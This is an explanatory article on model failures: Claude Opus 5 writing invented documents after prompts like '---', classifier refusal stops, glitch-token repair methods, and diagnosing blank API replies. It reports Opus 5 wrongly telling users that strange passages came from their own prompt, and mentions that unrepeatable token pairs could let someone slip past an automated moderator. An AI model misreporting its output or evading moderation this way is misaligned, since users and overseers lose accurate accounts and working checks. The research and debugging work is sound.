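| `hi` | 34 | Normal reply |

The blogger attributes this to Markdown, a notation in which `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a line across the page. In this explanation, Opus 5 writes a document when the input is a valid Markdown block, and `--` isn't one.

The table doesn't quite support that rule. In standard Markdown a single hyphen is an empty list item, `1.` is an empty numbered item and `>` is an empty quotation, yet none of them had the effect. `===` did, although it has no special meaning without a line of text above it. The looser description that fits better is that all six triggers are marks people use to divide or head the sections of a text file.

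The averages are also too noisy to rank the triggers. The 72 calls covered 15 inputs, or about five calls each, and ten identical calls with `---` returned between 17 and 4,867 output tokens. One reply at the top of that range would raise a five-call average by almost 1,000 tokens. The gap between `##` and `---` may be chance, and `***`, at 254, is barely above some of the inputs that supposedly had no effect. The difference between `---` and `--` is more convincing because it is about 14-fold and the replies differed in kind as well as length.

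All ten of those calls ended with the stop reason "end_turn", so a program would not have detected a problem. Outside experiments, if an application puts a customer's comment under a `##` heading and the comment field is empty, the model may receive little more than the heading and return a fluent essay with the same stop reason.

### Continuing the user's own characters

Some replies began in the middle of a word, such as "'d like you to write". The blogger considered whether pieces of the chat template were leaking into the reply or Opus 5 was continuing the text the user had typed.

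To find out, the blogger sent a line of three dashes followed by "layout: post", like the start of the settings block that many website generators expect at the top of a page. The replies began with `_id`, `_title` and `_categories`, which turn the user's last word into `post_id`, `post_title` and `post_categories`. In another run the reply began with ": draft" and invented settings for an unfinished poem. The blogger concluded that no template could be responsible, because a template is fixed text and can't depend on the user's last word.

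This rules out leaked template text, but the server could still have left out the control tokens between the user's message and the reply. The model would then have carried on from "post" exactly as Opus 5 did.

Another of the blogger's tests makes that unlikely. The prompt "The quick brown fo" also stops mid-word, but in all 12 calls Opus 5 replied that the message seemed to be cut off. If the control tokens had been missing, it would probably have written "x" and continued. Opus 5 did continue when the blogger cut off a title inside a settings block, at "title: The Carto", with replies such as ": The Cartographer's Confession". Both prompts stop mid-word, so the missing letters can't explain the difference. The effect occurred on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, so the cause can't be a fault confined to one company's servers either.

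The LessWrong post compares this behaviour to that of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to answer users. That later training makes Opus 5 treat almost any input as a message. But an input like `---` looks like the start of a file rather than a message, so the model may go back to continuing text. The comparison has limits, because the replies kept Claude's style. In Nicholls's tests, imaginary users sometimes made harmful requests, and whenever Claude then appeared as itself, it did not comply.

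Opus 5 also sometimes mistook its own text for a user's message. In one reply it wrote a message from an imaginary user who was learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, broke off in mid-sentence, and opened a reasoning section in which it treated the message as real. It then gave the imaginary user baking advice. The blogger saw this twice, and found stray reasoning markers in about 1% of all replies. When users of the second trigger asked Opus 5 why it had written a strange passage, it consistently said the passage came from their own prompt.

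One reply also turned into a loop like the ones that affect structured output. It began with visible reasoning, although the blogger had disabled reasoning, and by character 1,488 it contained a good two-sentence answer asking the user to clarify. It then produced line after line of "Done.", "Final." and "Answer.". Of the 262 non-blank lines, 195 were shorter than 12 characters. The reply left the loop only after character 5,333, when it gave the answer it had already drafted.

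### The effect of a system prompt

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The Bedrock calls had none, so on Anthropic's API the blogger tested whether adding one would help. The prompt from the user was `---` each time:

| System prompt | Reasoning | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Various | 7–10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Disabled | 9 of 12 |
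| "You are a helpful assistant." | Adaptive | 1 of 12 |
| One line saying that Claude is chatting with a user through a messaging interface | Not stated | 0 of 24 |

Adaptive reasoning, which lets the model decide how much to reason before it replies, made no difference without a system prompt, and 10 of 12 replies were still documents. Combined with the helpful-assistant line, it cut the number of documents from nine to one, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. The blogger had made only four calls per setting in an earlier test on Bedrock, where replies averaged 209 tokens at the highest effort and 2,794 with reasoning disabled. That result had suggested that reasoning alone would fix the problem.

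The messaging line worked much better than anything else, though with only 24 calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. The blogger believes a system prompt must mention a user and a conversation, because an empty message only makes sense if somebody is sending messages. That is plausible, but the messaging line also gave the model its name and was longer than the other line. Someone would have to test the parts separately to find out which one matters.

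The blogger also said that chatbots with a proper system prompt were safe. That may be true for `---`, but "see the below —" triggered invented text on claude.ai, which has a system prompt. Anthropic reported in a document dated 24 July that the safety instructions in that prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. Nicholls's prompts on claude.ai also included personal notes about the user, which the replies worked into the invented text. Apparently a system prompt that stops one trigger may not stop another, but no one has tested both triggers with the same system prompt.

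### Refusal stops with no visible text

While trying out unfinished titles on Anthropic's API, the blogger found one that never got an answer. All 12 calls with "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" came back with no text and the stop reason "refusal". Variations on the title gave this:

| Prompt | Refusal stops |
|---|---|
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of | 12 of 12 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads | 7 of 12 |
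| # Maintenance Log 447: | 4 of 12 |
| # Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of | 1 of 12 |
| # Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of | 0 of 12 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of | 0 of 12 |

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, this stop reason means that a safety classifier, a separate program that checks for prohibited content, declined the request. The classifier can do this before the model writes anything or partway through the reply. Anthropic warns that harmless requests can also trigger it.

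The blogger didn't know why a maintenance log would trigger a refusal. The classifier was probably reacting to what Opus 5 wrote after the heading, which differed from call to call. A classifier that checked only the prompt would presumably have treated identical prompts the same way, but "# Maintenance Log 447:" got through in eight of 12 calls. The API also returns a category with each refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio", if one fits. The blog post doesn't give the categories, which could have narrowed down the cause.

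Of the 720 direct calls, 10.7% ended in a refusal stop, and almost all of those had unfinished documents as prompts. For some of these replies, the usage record listed 45 to 70 output tokens, but the visible text was only "#". Another broke off at "Here's a complete c". The blogger infers that the model wrote more than the API returned. Reasoning tokens could explain some of the difference in calls with reasoning enabled. Otherwise, the server may hold back the latest text until the classifier has checked it, though this is a guess.

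These replies have the stop reason "refusal", unlike blank replies caused by an early end token. A caller who checks only the text could easily confuse the two and look for a bad token in the word "Cartographer".

Anthropic lists a refused request as "succeeded" even in a batch job. When the model itself declines to help, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic says that retrying a refused request on the same model usually leads to another refusal, and recommends trying a different model. The blogger's results are consistent with this for the full title, but a second attempt with "# Maintenance Log 447:" alone would have worked about two times in three.

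Under its September 2026 rules, Anthropic does not charge for a refusal that comes before any output, unless the refusal falls into one of three categories, which include "bio" but not "cyber".

### Common tokens in an unusual prompt

The introduction to *GlitchPatch*, by Tang and colleagues, uses Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, citing a 2026 source by Hruss. The paper describes glitch tokens as anomalous vocabulary entries that can make a model's output inconsistent with its input. Opus 5's reply to three dashes, a story about a cartographer, fits the part about inconsistent output.

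`---` and `##` are common in web pages, code repositories and text files, so they aren't rare tokens for a model trained on such material. Opus 5 also used them correctly. After `---` and "layout: post", it wrote more settings in the right format, so it had almost certainly learned how the dashes are used.

The triggers also don't share a single token. `##`, `===`, a settings block ending in "post" and "see the below —" have no text in common, whereas the *ertodd* failures of 2023 disappeared as soon as the tokenizer split that one string differently. As further evidence, the system prompt removed the problem even though it contained nothing about what three dashes mean and left the token's embedding unchanged.

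Opus 5's completions also depended on the meaning of ordinary words in these prompts. For "# The Lighthouse Keeper of", it completed the title with real coastal towns such as Aberdyfi. For "# The Cartographer of", 10 of 12 completions contained a word for absence, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten", from a list the blogger had drawn up in advance. The cobbler prompt produced place names in all 24 calls, and the archivist prompt produced absence words in 15 of 24. These differences couldn't have occurred if the tokens for these words had carried no information for the model.

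Nobody seems to have published results for Opus 5's triggers on the repetition, spelling and length tasks that Tang and colleagues use to identify glitch tokens.

The same sentence in *GlitchPatch* lists GPT-5 and GPT-6 as further cases. The GPT-5 example is Finke's experiment, which did test individual tokens. The GPT-6 example is a bug report about an endless repetition loop, but such loops also occur with words as common as "are". The three examples are therefore not equally good evidence that glitch tokens persist.

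### How far to trust the study, and whether Anthropic fixed the problem

The main study is a blog post about tests that took a few hours. The blogger says they "mostly steered and paid the token bill". Claude Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis, so it helped to interpret its own failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed the work, recalculated the statistics with its own code and refuted two of the findings.

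However, the blogger published the test scripts, the raw replies and a list of withdrawn claims, which is more than most reports about other models offer. Each reply has a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can't show whether a reply's classification is correct, and the post doesn't explain who decided what counted as a document in the system-prompt tests. A few misjudged replies would not matter, though, for a difference as large as 9 of 12 against 0 of 24.

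The results for job titles deserve more caution. The blogger doubled the number of calls for the less clear titles after seeing the first results, which can make a chance pattern look more reliable than it is. Opus 5 had also predicted the pattern before the blogger measured it. Using a fixed word list limits how much that prediction could affect the count, but it could still have affected which titles the blogger chose to test.

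Independent users confirmed the basic effect on claude.ai, through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Several also saw it with Opus 4.8, the previous version. Their examples are weak evidence of what Opus 5 typically wrote. Many of the shared replies concern mental illness or AI safety, and one commenter suspected that a safety-related stage of training had caused this. The LessWrong post's author thought that people were more likely to share such replies than recipes, but agreed that such replies were more common than usual. The commenter then added that they had almost always used "see the transcript below", which may have influenced the subject.

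Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote the essay, and no later statement seems to have appeared. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably with Opus 5, though Opus 4.8 was still susceptible, and a LessWrong commenter reported that the trigger had stopped working on claude.ai. These reports suggest a fix, but a change in how Anthropic routes a user's requests could look the same to that user. Another commenter had compared accounts on the same subscription tier and found that some never showed the effect, perhaps because of routing.

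If Anthropic fixed the problem, it may have changed the model or only the system prompt on claude.ai. Repeating the blogger's API calls without a system prompt would show which. If `---` still produces documents in those calls, the model probably hasn't changed, and developers who send short prompts without a system prompt still have the problem.

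## Replacing a failing token with smaller ones

The inputs that made Opus 5 write stories had no token in common, which is evidence against a bad token as the cause but not a direct test. A direct test would split a prompt into different tokens without changing its text. In the *GlitchPatch* preprint, Tang and colleagues looked for such a split for each of the 265,098 failing tokens in their ten models. They were trying to repair the failures, but each successful repair is also evidence about the cause.

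### Same text, different token IDs

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but other sequences of token IDs decode to the same text. For example, "fortawesome" is a single token that made a model describe a fort-building game. When GlitchPatch replaces it with shorter tokens that spell the same string, the model gives the relevant answer about the icon library.

This is better evidence than the earlier comparison with "fort awesome", which added a space and so changed the text as well as the tokens. The 2023 *ertodd* tests also changed the letters around the failing token.

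Let $T(x)$ be the token IDs that the tokenizer produces for a text $x$, $R$ the replacement and $D$ the conversion back to text. Every replacement must satisfy

$$D(R(T(x))) = D(T(x)).$$

The model's weights stay the same, and in these tests the model always outputs its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain a different reply. If the failure disappears, the original token was at least part of the cause.

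The test depends on models being able to read text that is split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this using splits the models had never seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with a random split and 90.8% with one token per character. GlitchPatch changes far less of the prompt, since it splits only the failing tokens.

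Base models are less suitable for the test. Zheng and colleagues found that base models also understand unusually split text but treat it as misspelled and imitate the supposed mistakes until their output becomes nonsense. A tester could mistake that nonsense for the original failure.

### Why deleting merge rules backfires

Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler repair, deleting the merge rule that produces each failing token. One such token in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure". Deleting its merge rule leaves the string in smaller pieces, but the tokenizer also needs "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails the quiz on it.

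Deleting the rules for all failing tokens fixed 40.73% of the failures in Qwen3.8-27B and broke 6.48% of the normal tokens. Normal tokens outnumber failing ones by more than seven to one in this vocabulary, so the deletion fixed about 12,000 tokens and broke about 14,200. The share of the vocabulary that fails rose from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Deleting more rules, so that the tokens split into smaller pieces, didn't reliably help:

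| Merge rules deleted | Failures fixed, Qwen3.8-27B | Failures fixed, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The last merge of each failing token | 40.73% | 36.82% |
| Also the merges that form its pieces | 44.23% | 33.14% |
| Also the merges one level below | 38.61% | 37.84% |

The number of broken normal tokens grew at every level. Tang and colleagues could avoid that damage by applying the same splits only where a failing token appeared in the input, but this fixed just 39.69% to 45.03% of Qwen's failures. Splitting the tokens into single bytes fixed 51.29%.

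When retokenization is used to find the cause of a failure, a wrong reply after an obvious split doesn't rule out the suspect token. More than half of the failures in this experiment persisted after an obvious split, and most of those disappeared with a better one.

### The search for a replacement

GlitchPatch searches the whole vocabulary for tokens that together spell a failing token, including ones that never occur in the failing token's merge history. It treats each byte boundary as a point and connects two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. A route from the first point to the last is a possible replacement. If "ra" and "structure" are normal tokens, they form one route through "rastructure", and "rast", "ruct" and "ure" might form another.

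Testing every route would take too long. The program therefore estimates how often each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces fails on a few extra prompts, and keeps the eight most promising routes. It discards any that fail one of three check tests, on repetition, spelling and length, and runs the rest on 12 further prompts to calculate their utility:

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}.$$

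Here $g$ is the failing token and $p$ is its replacement. $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts that the model fails with the original token but passes with the replacement, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number it passes with the original but fails with the replacement. The model passes $m_+$ of the $m = 12$ prompts with the original token. $\Delta$ is the number of tokens the replacement adds, which is at most $B = 8$. The default weights are $\kappa = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$.

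Suppose the model passes four of the 12 prompts with the original token. A three-piece replacement keeps those four and fixes seven of the other eight, so its utility is

$$\frac{7}{12} - 0 - 0.02 \cdot \frac{2}{8} \approx 0.58.$$

A two-piece replacement fixes all eight but breaks one of the four:

$$\frac{8}{12} - 2 \cdot \frac{1}{4} - 0.02 \cdot \frac{1}{8} \approx 0.16.$$

The model passes 11 of 12 prompts with either replacement, but the formula heavily penalizes breaking something that worked.

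The best replacement must have a utility above 0.05, which is true of any replacement that fixes at least one prompt and breaks none. It must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, which makes it harder for a replacement to pass by luck.

If the model fails all 12 prompts with the original token, GlitchPatch does not replace it, because $m_+$ is zero and the utility is undefined. This affected only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's failing tokens.

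### The rule table at run time

The search happens in advance and produces a table that maps each repairable token ID to its replacement IDs. When a request arrives, the tokenizer encodes it as usual. The program then looks up each ID once and replaces those it finds in the table. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, which isn't in the table, so it remains a single token even though the tokenizer built it from "rastructure".

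None of the normal tokens broke in the full vocabulary test, because a normal token's ID never matches a rule. The swap could still affect how the model reads the surrounding words, so Tang and colleagues tested it with 1,500 questions about other parts of a sentence that contained a repaired token. The swap corrected six wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong.

When one request in ten contains a listed token, replies take less than 0.1% longer on average. But the table works only for one version of a model and must be rebuilt after any further training. Rebuilding it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors. Using the table also requires control over the token IDs that reach the model, so a caller who can send only text to an API can't use it.

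### Which failures disappeared

GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of the failing tokens on average, ranging from 80.50% for Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% for Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of the vocabulary that fails dropped from 14.88% to 2.27%. A token counted as fixed only if the model then passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks with prompts the search had not used.

For Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues also explain what happened to the rest:

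| Outcome | Share of the 29,451 failing tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 87.5% |
| No alternative path through normal tokens | 5.0% |
| Best replacement below the utility threshold | about 5.6% |
| Replacement accepted, but the model failed the final quiz | about 1.7% |
| Failed all 12 prompts at the start, or the winner failed the last check | about 0.2% |

Tokens with no alternative path are short units or single bytes. Retokenization can't test whether these tokens cause a failure, because there is nothing suitable to replace them with. GlitchPatch worked better on tokens with more alternatives, fixing 98.7% of those with over 50 paths.

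The repair also helped outside the quiz. On the sample of failing tokens that Tang and colleagues had tried in three realistic tasks, mean accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%:

| Task | Original tokens | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence word for word | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Using the token as an identifier in code | 52.6% | 68.3% |

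The copying result is the most reliable because a program can compare the strings exactly. For the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether an answer was relevant to the named thing, so a relevant answer with wrong facts could count as correct. About a third of the answers were still wrong after the repair, partly because GlitchPatch had no rule for 10% to 22% of the sampled tokens, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues give no scores for ordinary names on the same tasks, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error is caused by tokens.

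### Reading the token or seeing its letters

Splitting a token could also help when the token is well trained, because it shows the model more of a string's spelling. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into characters raised scores on string tasks by up to 14%. Some of the spelling and length failures that splitting repaired may therefore have come from the model's ordinary difficulty with letters rather than from undertrained tokens.

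This can't explain most of the results, though. GlitchPatch still fixed 82.24% of the tokens that failed the repetition task, which doesn't require counting or naming letters. If the fixes came from seeing the letters, splitting tokens into characters or bytes should have worked best, but it fixed only about half of the failures, even with no limit on length. The results also don't look like random flips caused by any small change to the input, since the swap changed only 13 of the 1,500 answers that didn't depend on the token.

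The 2023 tests did not settle whether a model fails to read such a token or only to write it. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues placed failing tokens in passages of about 200 tokens and measured how well each model predicted the next 32 tokens, with and without the repair. Those 32 tokens were the same in both cases, and the model did not have to write the failing token. The repair reduced prediction loss on them by 3.8% on average. The failing tokens must therefore have given the models less information about the text than their replacements did, so at least part of the problem is in reading. The effect is small, presumably because the rest of the passage also helps the model predict what comes next.

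GlitchPatch can't repair a failure that begins in the output. When newer GPT-5 models put lottery phrases into tool calls, users reported no such phrases in their prompts, so a rule would have had nothing to replace.

### Three repairs inside the model

Earlier methods change the model's calculations or weights rather than the token IDs. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the values of individual neurons while the model runs. It finds neurons in the later layers that are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and others that are inactive for all of them. When a failing token appears, it raises the values of the usually active neurons and reduces those of the usually inactive ones.

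GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced with GlitchQuiz, mixes a failing token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours and needs no training. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) instead adds small trainable branches to the later layers and trains them on failing tokens paired with the right answers. The branches increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and switch on only when the prompt contains a listed token.

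For both methods with a published fix rate, Tang and colleagues measured a lower one:

| Method | What it changes | Result in its own paper | Fix rate in the *GlitchPatch* comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Neuron values | 50.06% fixed | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | Unsafe replies down from 96.36% to 2.87% | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches | 86.88% fixed | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs | 85.10% fixed | 85.10% |

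The original tests of GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner used older models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and their main results count only repetition failures. Neither difference seems to explain much of the gap in results. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested, Fan and colleagues report a fix rate of 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, compared with 68.07% in the *GlitchPatch* preprint. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that fail repetition, the averages were 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner, slightly lower than before.

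The prompts probably matter more. Fan and colleagues trained GlitchCleaner with the same prompt template they had used to find the failing tokens, then tested whether the model gave the right answers for those tokens. A high score could mean that the model memorized the answers to one question and might still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

The groups may also have built GlitchProber differently. In Fan and colleagues' speed test, a simple version of it cut Llama 2's output from 66.30 to 11.82 tokens per second, while Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 9%. Versions that differ this much in speed may also differ in how many tokens they fix.

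None of these comparisons is independent. Tang and colleagues developed both GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit and chose the settings for the competing methods. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's fix rates from its original paper instead of remeasuring them, and seem to have applied those rates to their own, different lists of failing tokens.

The results for unsafe replies are even harder to compare. Before any repair, the models gave unsafe replies to 96.36% of the prompts in the GlitchEdit study but 23.4% in the *GlitchPatch* preprint, so the prompts must have been very different. In the preprint, GlitchEdit lowered the rate to 8.8% and GlitchPatch lowered it to 6.1%.

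Retokenization is a better test of cause than the internal methods because GlitchPatch relies only on what the model has already learned about the smaller tokens. GlitchCleaner teaches the model the right answer, so its success shows only that the model can learn it. GlitchProber changes how the model processes the prompt, and with Llama 2 it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

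### Well-trained tokens that fail as a pair

A successful retokenization doesn't prove that the original token lacked training. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with tokens that were well trained but appeared in very unlikely combinations. The phrase サーミ能, for example, consists of two incomplete tokens that each contain part of the character ミ. It mixes Japanese phonetic characters with a Chinese one in an unusual way, so a model has probably never seen those two tokens together.

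Jang and colleagues used Land and Bartolo's measurements to discard the less-trained half of each vocabulary, then built up to 100 unlikely pairs per model from the rest. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model couldn't repeat it in any of four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with similar training, and then the original phrases again with the split moved to the edges of the characters:

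| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Unlikely pairs of incomplete tokens | Same phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

The new split reduced failures in four of the five models, and by at least 90% in two of them. This is strong evidence that the incomplete tokens caused the failures, because the new sequences are longer and the tokenizer would never produce them itself. Command R was the exception. Jang and colleagues couldn't explain why, but they suggest that its much larger vocabulary may have affected how well its tokens were trained.

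GlitchPatch would probably miss many of these pairs. Its table contains rules for single token IDs, so if both tokens pass the quiz on their own, neither has a rule. One of the four prompts asked for the output of a short Python program that prints user names, and Jang and colleagues warn that someone could avoid an automated moderator by choosing a name the model can't repeat.

None of these works measures API errors. The repair studies don't count blank replies separately, so GlitchPatch may have fixed some without the results showing it. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* comes closest to addressing software failures. It proves that a byte-level tokenizer whose vocabulary is smaller than the full set of Unicode characters must either leave some text unrepresentable or allow invalid UTF-8, which breaks programs that expect valid text. It doesn't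 estimate how often models produce such output.

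## How to tell a token failure from an ordinary error

GlitchPatch replaces token IDs inside the system, but most people who call a hosted model can send only text. They can narrow the cause of a failure by saving everything the server returns, repeating the call, checking how the string splits into tokens, and then changing one thing at a time. The saved response is often enough to identify the cause.

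### What to save

A token failure and an ordinary error can look the same on screen. Anthropic's published sample code for handling stop reasons returns an empty string if a finished response contains no text. A program that copies this code shows the same blank line whether the model ended its turn immediately or its text went into another field. The caller should therefore save the raw response with its status code, stop reason, usage record and headers, along with the exact request and the time.

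The response also includes a model name, which can be more precise than the one in the request. In *Responses API returning \t\t\n\n*, the developer had set the model to "4o", and the log showed the August 2024 version. This mattered because the November version worked.

Automatic retries can hide failures. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the official client library resends a request up to twice after a connection error, a rate limit or a server error. The program receives an error only if all three attempts fail. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, the program would receive errors in $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of its calls. Testers should switch retries off so that they can see every failed attempt.

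The tester should save every event in a streamed reply, because an error can arrive after status 200 and Anthropic's API leaves the stop reason empty in the first event.

### Stop fields at three providers

| Event | OpenAI, Chat Completions | OpenAI, Responses | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end | stop | completed | end_turn | STOP |
| Caller's stop sequence | stop | (not supported) | stop_sequence | STOP |
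| Output limit | length | incomplete, max_output_tokens | max_tokens | MAX_TOKENS |
| Safety filter | content_filter | incomplete, content_filter | refusal | SAFETY and several others |

Google has the most detailed list of finish reasons. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* has separate values for forbidden terms, prohibited content, sensitive personal information and possible copyright violations. The last of these, RECITATION, could interrupt a test that asks the model to copy a long published passage. There are also values for replies blocked by Google's Model Armor service (MODEL_ARMOR) and for invalid tool calls (MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL). Chat Completions and Anthropic have no value for invalid tool calls, so their callers have to parse a tool call to find out whether it is valid.

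A normal stop doesn't guarantee any text. In OpenAI's Responses interface, a message can contain only a refusal, and a program that reads only the output text then shows a blank. Anthropic's "pause_turn" means a loop of server-run tools, such as web search, reached its limit, which is ten rounds by default. The program should send the unfinished turn back so the model can continue. Otherwise, the user may never see an answer.

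### Likely causes

| Observation | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Blank text, normal stop, one to three output tokens | End token came first; text added after a tool result; reply began with a stop sequence | Repeat in a new conversation without stop sequences |
| Blank text, normal stop, many output tokens | Text in another field, such as a refusal or a tool call; parser lost the text; model wrote only whitespace | Read every item in the raw response |
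| Refusal or filter stop | Safety classifier reacted to the prompt or the reply | Read the category, then try another model |
| Output limit, no visible text | Hidden reasoning used the allowance | Read the reasoning token count and raise the limit |
| Output limit, text full of blanks | Whitespace loop | Find where the blanks start, then remove the schema |
| Client error (400s) | Unsupported setting; edited history; rate or spending limit; control-token text; at some providers, a reply that failed a check | Read the message, then send a common word with the same settings |
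| Server error (500s) | Outage; overload; time-out; exception in a parser | Check the status page and alternate with a common word |
| Valid JSON with a wrong value | Under-trained token; no suitable answer in the input; schema blocked the right answer | Search the input for the value, then repeat without the schema |

Anthropic lists token counts in the usage record even for refusals it doesn't bill, so a count above zero doesn't prove that the caller paid for hidden text.

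The test itself can cause client errors. Li and colleagues supplied the first words of each answer, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that end with a partly written reply. Claude Opus 5.5 also rejects requests that disable reasoning, so nobody can repeat the Opus 5 tests on it with reasoning off.

Swapping a word in an old conversation can also cause an error, because Claude 5.1 and later models check whether anything before a saved block of reasoning has changed. If a tester replaces the suspect string in an earlier message with a common word, the edited version may return a 400 error while the original still runs, which makes the common word look like the cause. Starting a new conversation for every call avoids this.

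The status code alone doesn't identify the cause of an error. Anthropic returns a 400 when an organization reaches a spending limit it set for itself, and OpenAI uses 429 both for requests sent too quickly and for an exhausted balance. According to OpenAI's *error codes* page, retrying can't fix a billing error.

### Blank replies at the output limit

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows an example usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. If the caller had set a limit of 1,000 and the reasoning had come first, the reply would have been blank. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with these models.

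Many callers set far lower limits. In a February 2026 thread, also titled *Responses API*, a developer tried GPT-5.2-Codex with a prompt about a common type of attack on web servers. Each setting got five calls:

| Reasoning effort | Blank with a limit of 350 | Blank with a limit of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| High | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The results hardly differ between the two limits, and the difference at low effort, two blanks against none, could easily be chance. Effort had a much clearer effect. Across both limits, all 10 high-effort calls came back blank, compared with 2 of 10 low-effort calls, a difference that chance would produce about seven times in 10,000. A short request to run unit tests also got blank replies in all five high-effort calls, even with a limit of 800. Neither prompt seems to have contained an unusual token.

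The status field normally shows when a reply has hit the output token limit, but callers should also compare the output count with the limit. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* describes a request with a limit of 200 that returned an incomplete reply marked as complete. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* reports replies with no visible text and always exactly 2,048 output tokens. Replies that end naturally vary in length, so the same round number every time suggests a limit, in this case a default that the developers hadn't set.

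The reasoning count can also be misleading. According to *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, Chat Completions withheld the whole answer when it hit the token limit and counted all 400 tokens as reasoning. If that is right, the model may have started its answer even when the record shows only reasoning tokens, so raising the limit is a better test than reading the count.

It is best to raise the token limit without changing anything else. A developer using gpt-oss-120b stopped occasional blank replies by lowering the reasoning effort and raising the limit together (*Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*). The developer's theory that reasoning had used up the limit is plausible, but making both changes at once left it unclear which was necessary.

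### Whether the string reached the model as one token

If these checks don't explain the failure, the next step is to find out how the tokenizer splits the string. OpenAI's tiktoken library can show the split for models with a public vocabulary. The tester has to encode the whole message, because a space or quotation mark beside the string can change the split, as happened with "rawdownload" in 2023.

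For a closed tokenizer, the input count in the usage record is a rough substitute. The tester sends the prompt once with one copy of the string and once with eleven, each after a space. If $N_1$ and $N_{11}$ are the two input counts, each copy takes about

$$\frac{N_{11} - N_1}{10}$$

tokens. Suppose the counts are 40 and 50. The string is then probably a single token. Counts of 40 and 70 would mean three tokens per copy, which makes a single bad token less likely, though one of the three could still be at fault. If the count stays at 40, the server probably removed the string before the model received it. That would look like ignored input to the user, but it is a filter and not a token failure.

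For models that support it, OpenAI's Chat Completions interface can also return the log probability $\ell$ of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position of the reply. The probability is $e^{\ell}$. Suppose the model should repeat a one-token string but writes something else. If the right token is listed with a log probability of −0.92, it had a probability of 40%, and the model came close to choosing it. A log probability of −4.61 corresponds to 1%, the threshold Land and Bartolo used.

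A token missing from a full list of the 20 most likely tokens has a probability of at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because the other 20 are all at least as likely. Its absence therefore shows that the model was unlikely to write the string, but doesn't quite meet Land and Bartolo's standard. The method also fails for a blank reply, which has no visible tokens to list.

### One change at a time

The tester now has a prompt that fails and can compare it with versions that differ in one respect:

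| Change | If the failure stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Common word in place of the string | The string matters, though not necessarily as a token | Look at the rest of the request or the server |
| Space inside the string | Consistent with a bad token | The token is still a suspect, because its pieces may fail too |
| Model with a different tokenizer | Consistent with a bad token | The text or the task is probably difficult in itself |
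| No schema | The schema, the mask or the parser is involved | The output format isn't the cause |
| Another system prompt | The model probably misread the situation | The cause is probably elsewhere |

A token failure can't be identified from a single row. Replacing `---` with "hi" stopped Opus 5's strange documents, but so did adding a one-line system prompt. A tester who had tried only the replacement would have blamed the three dashes.

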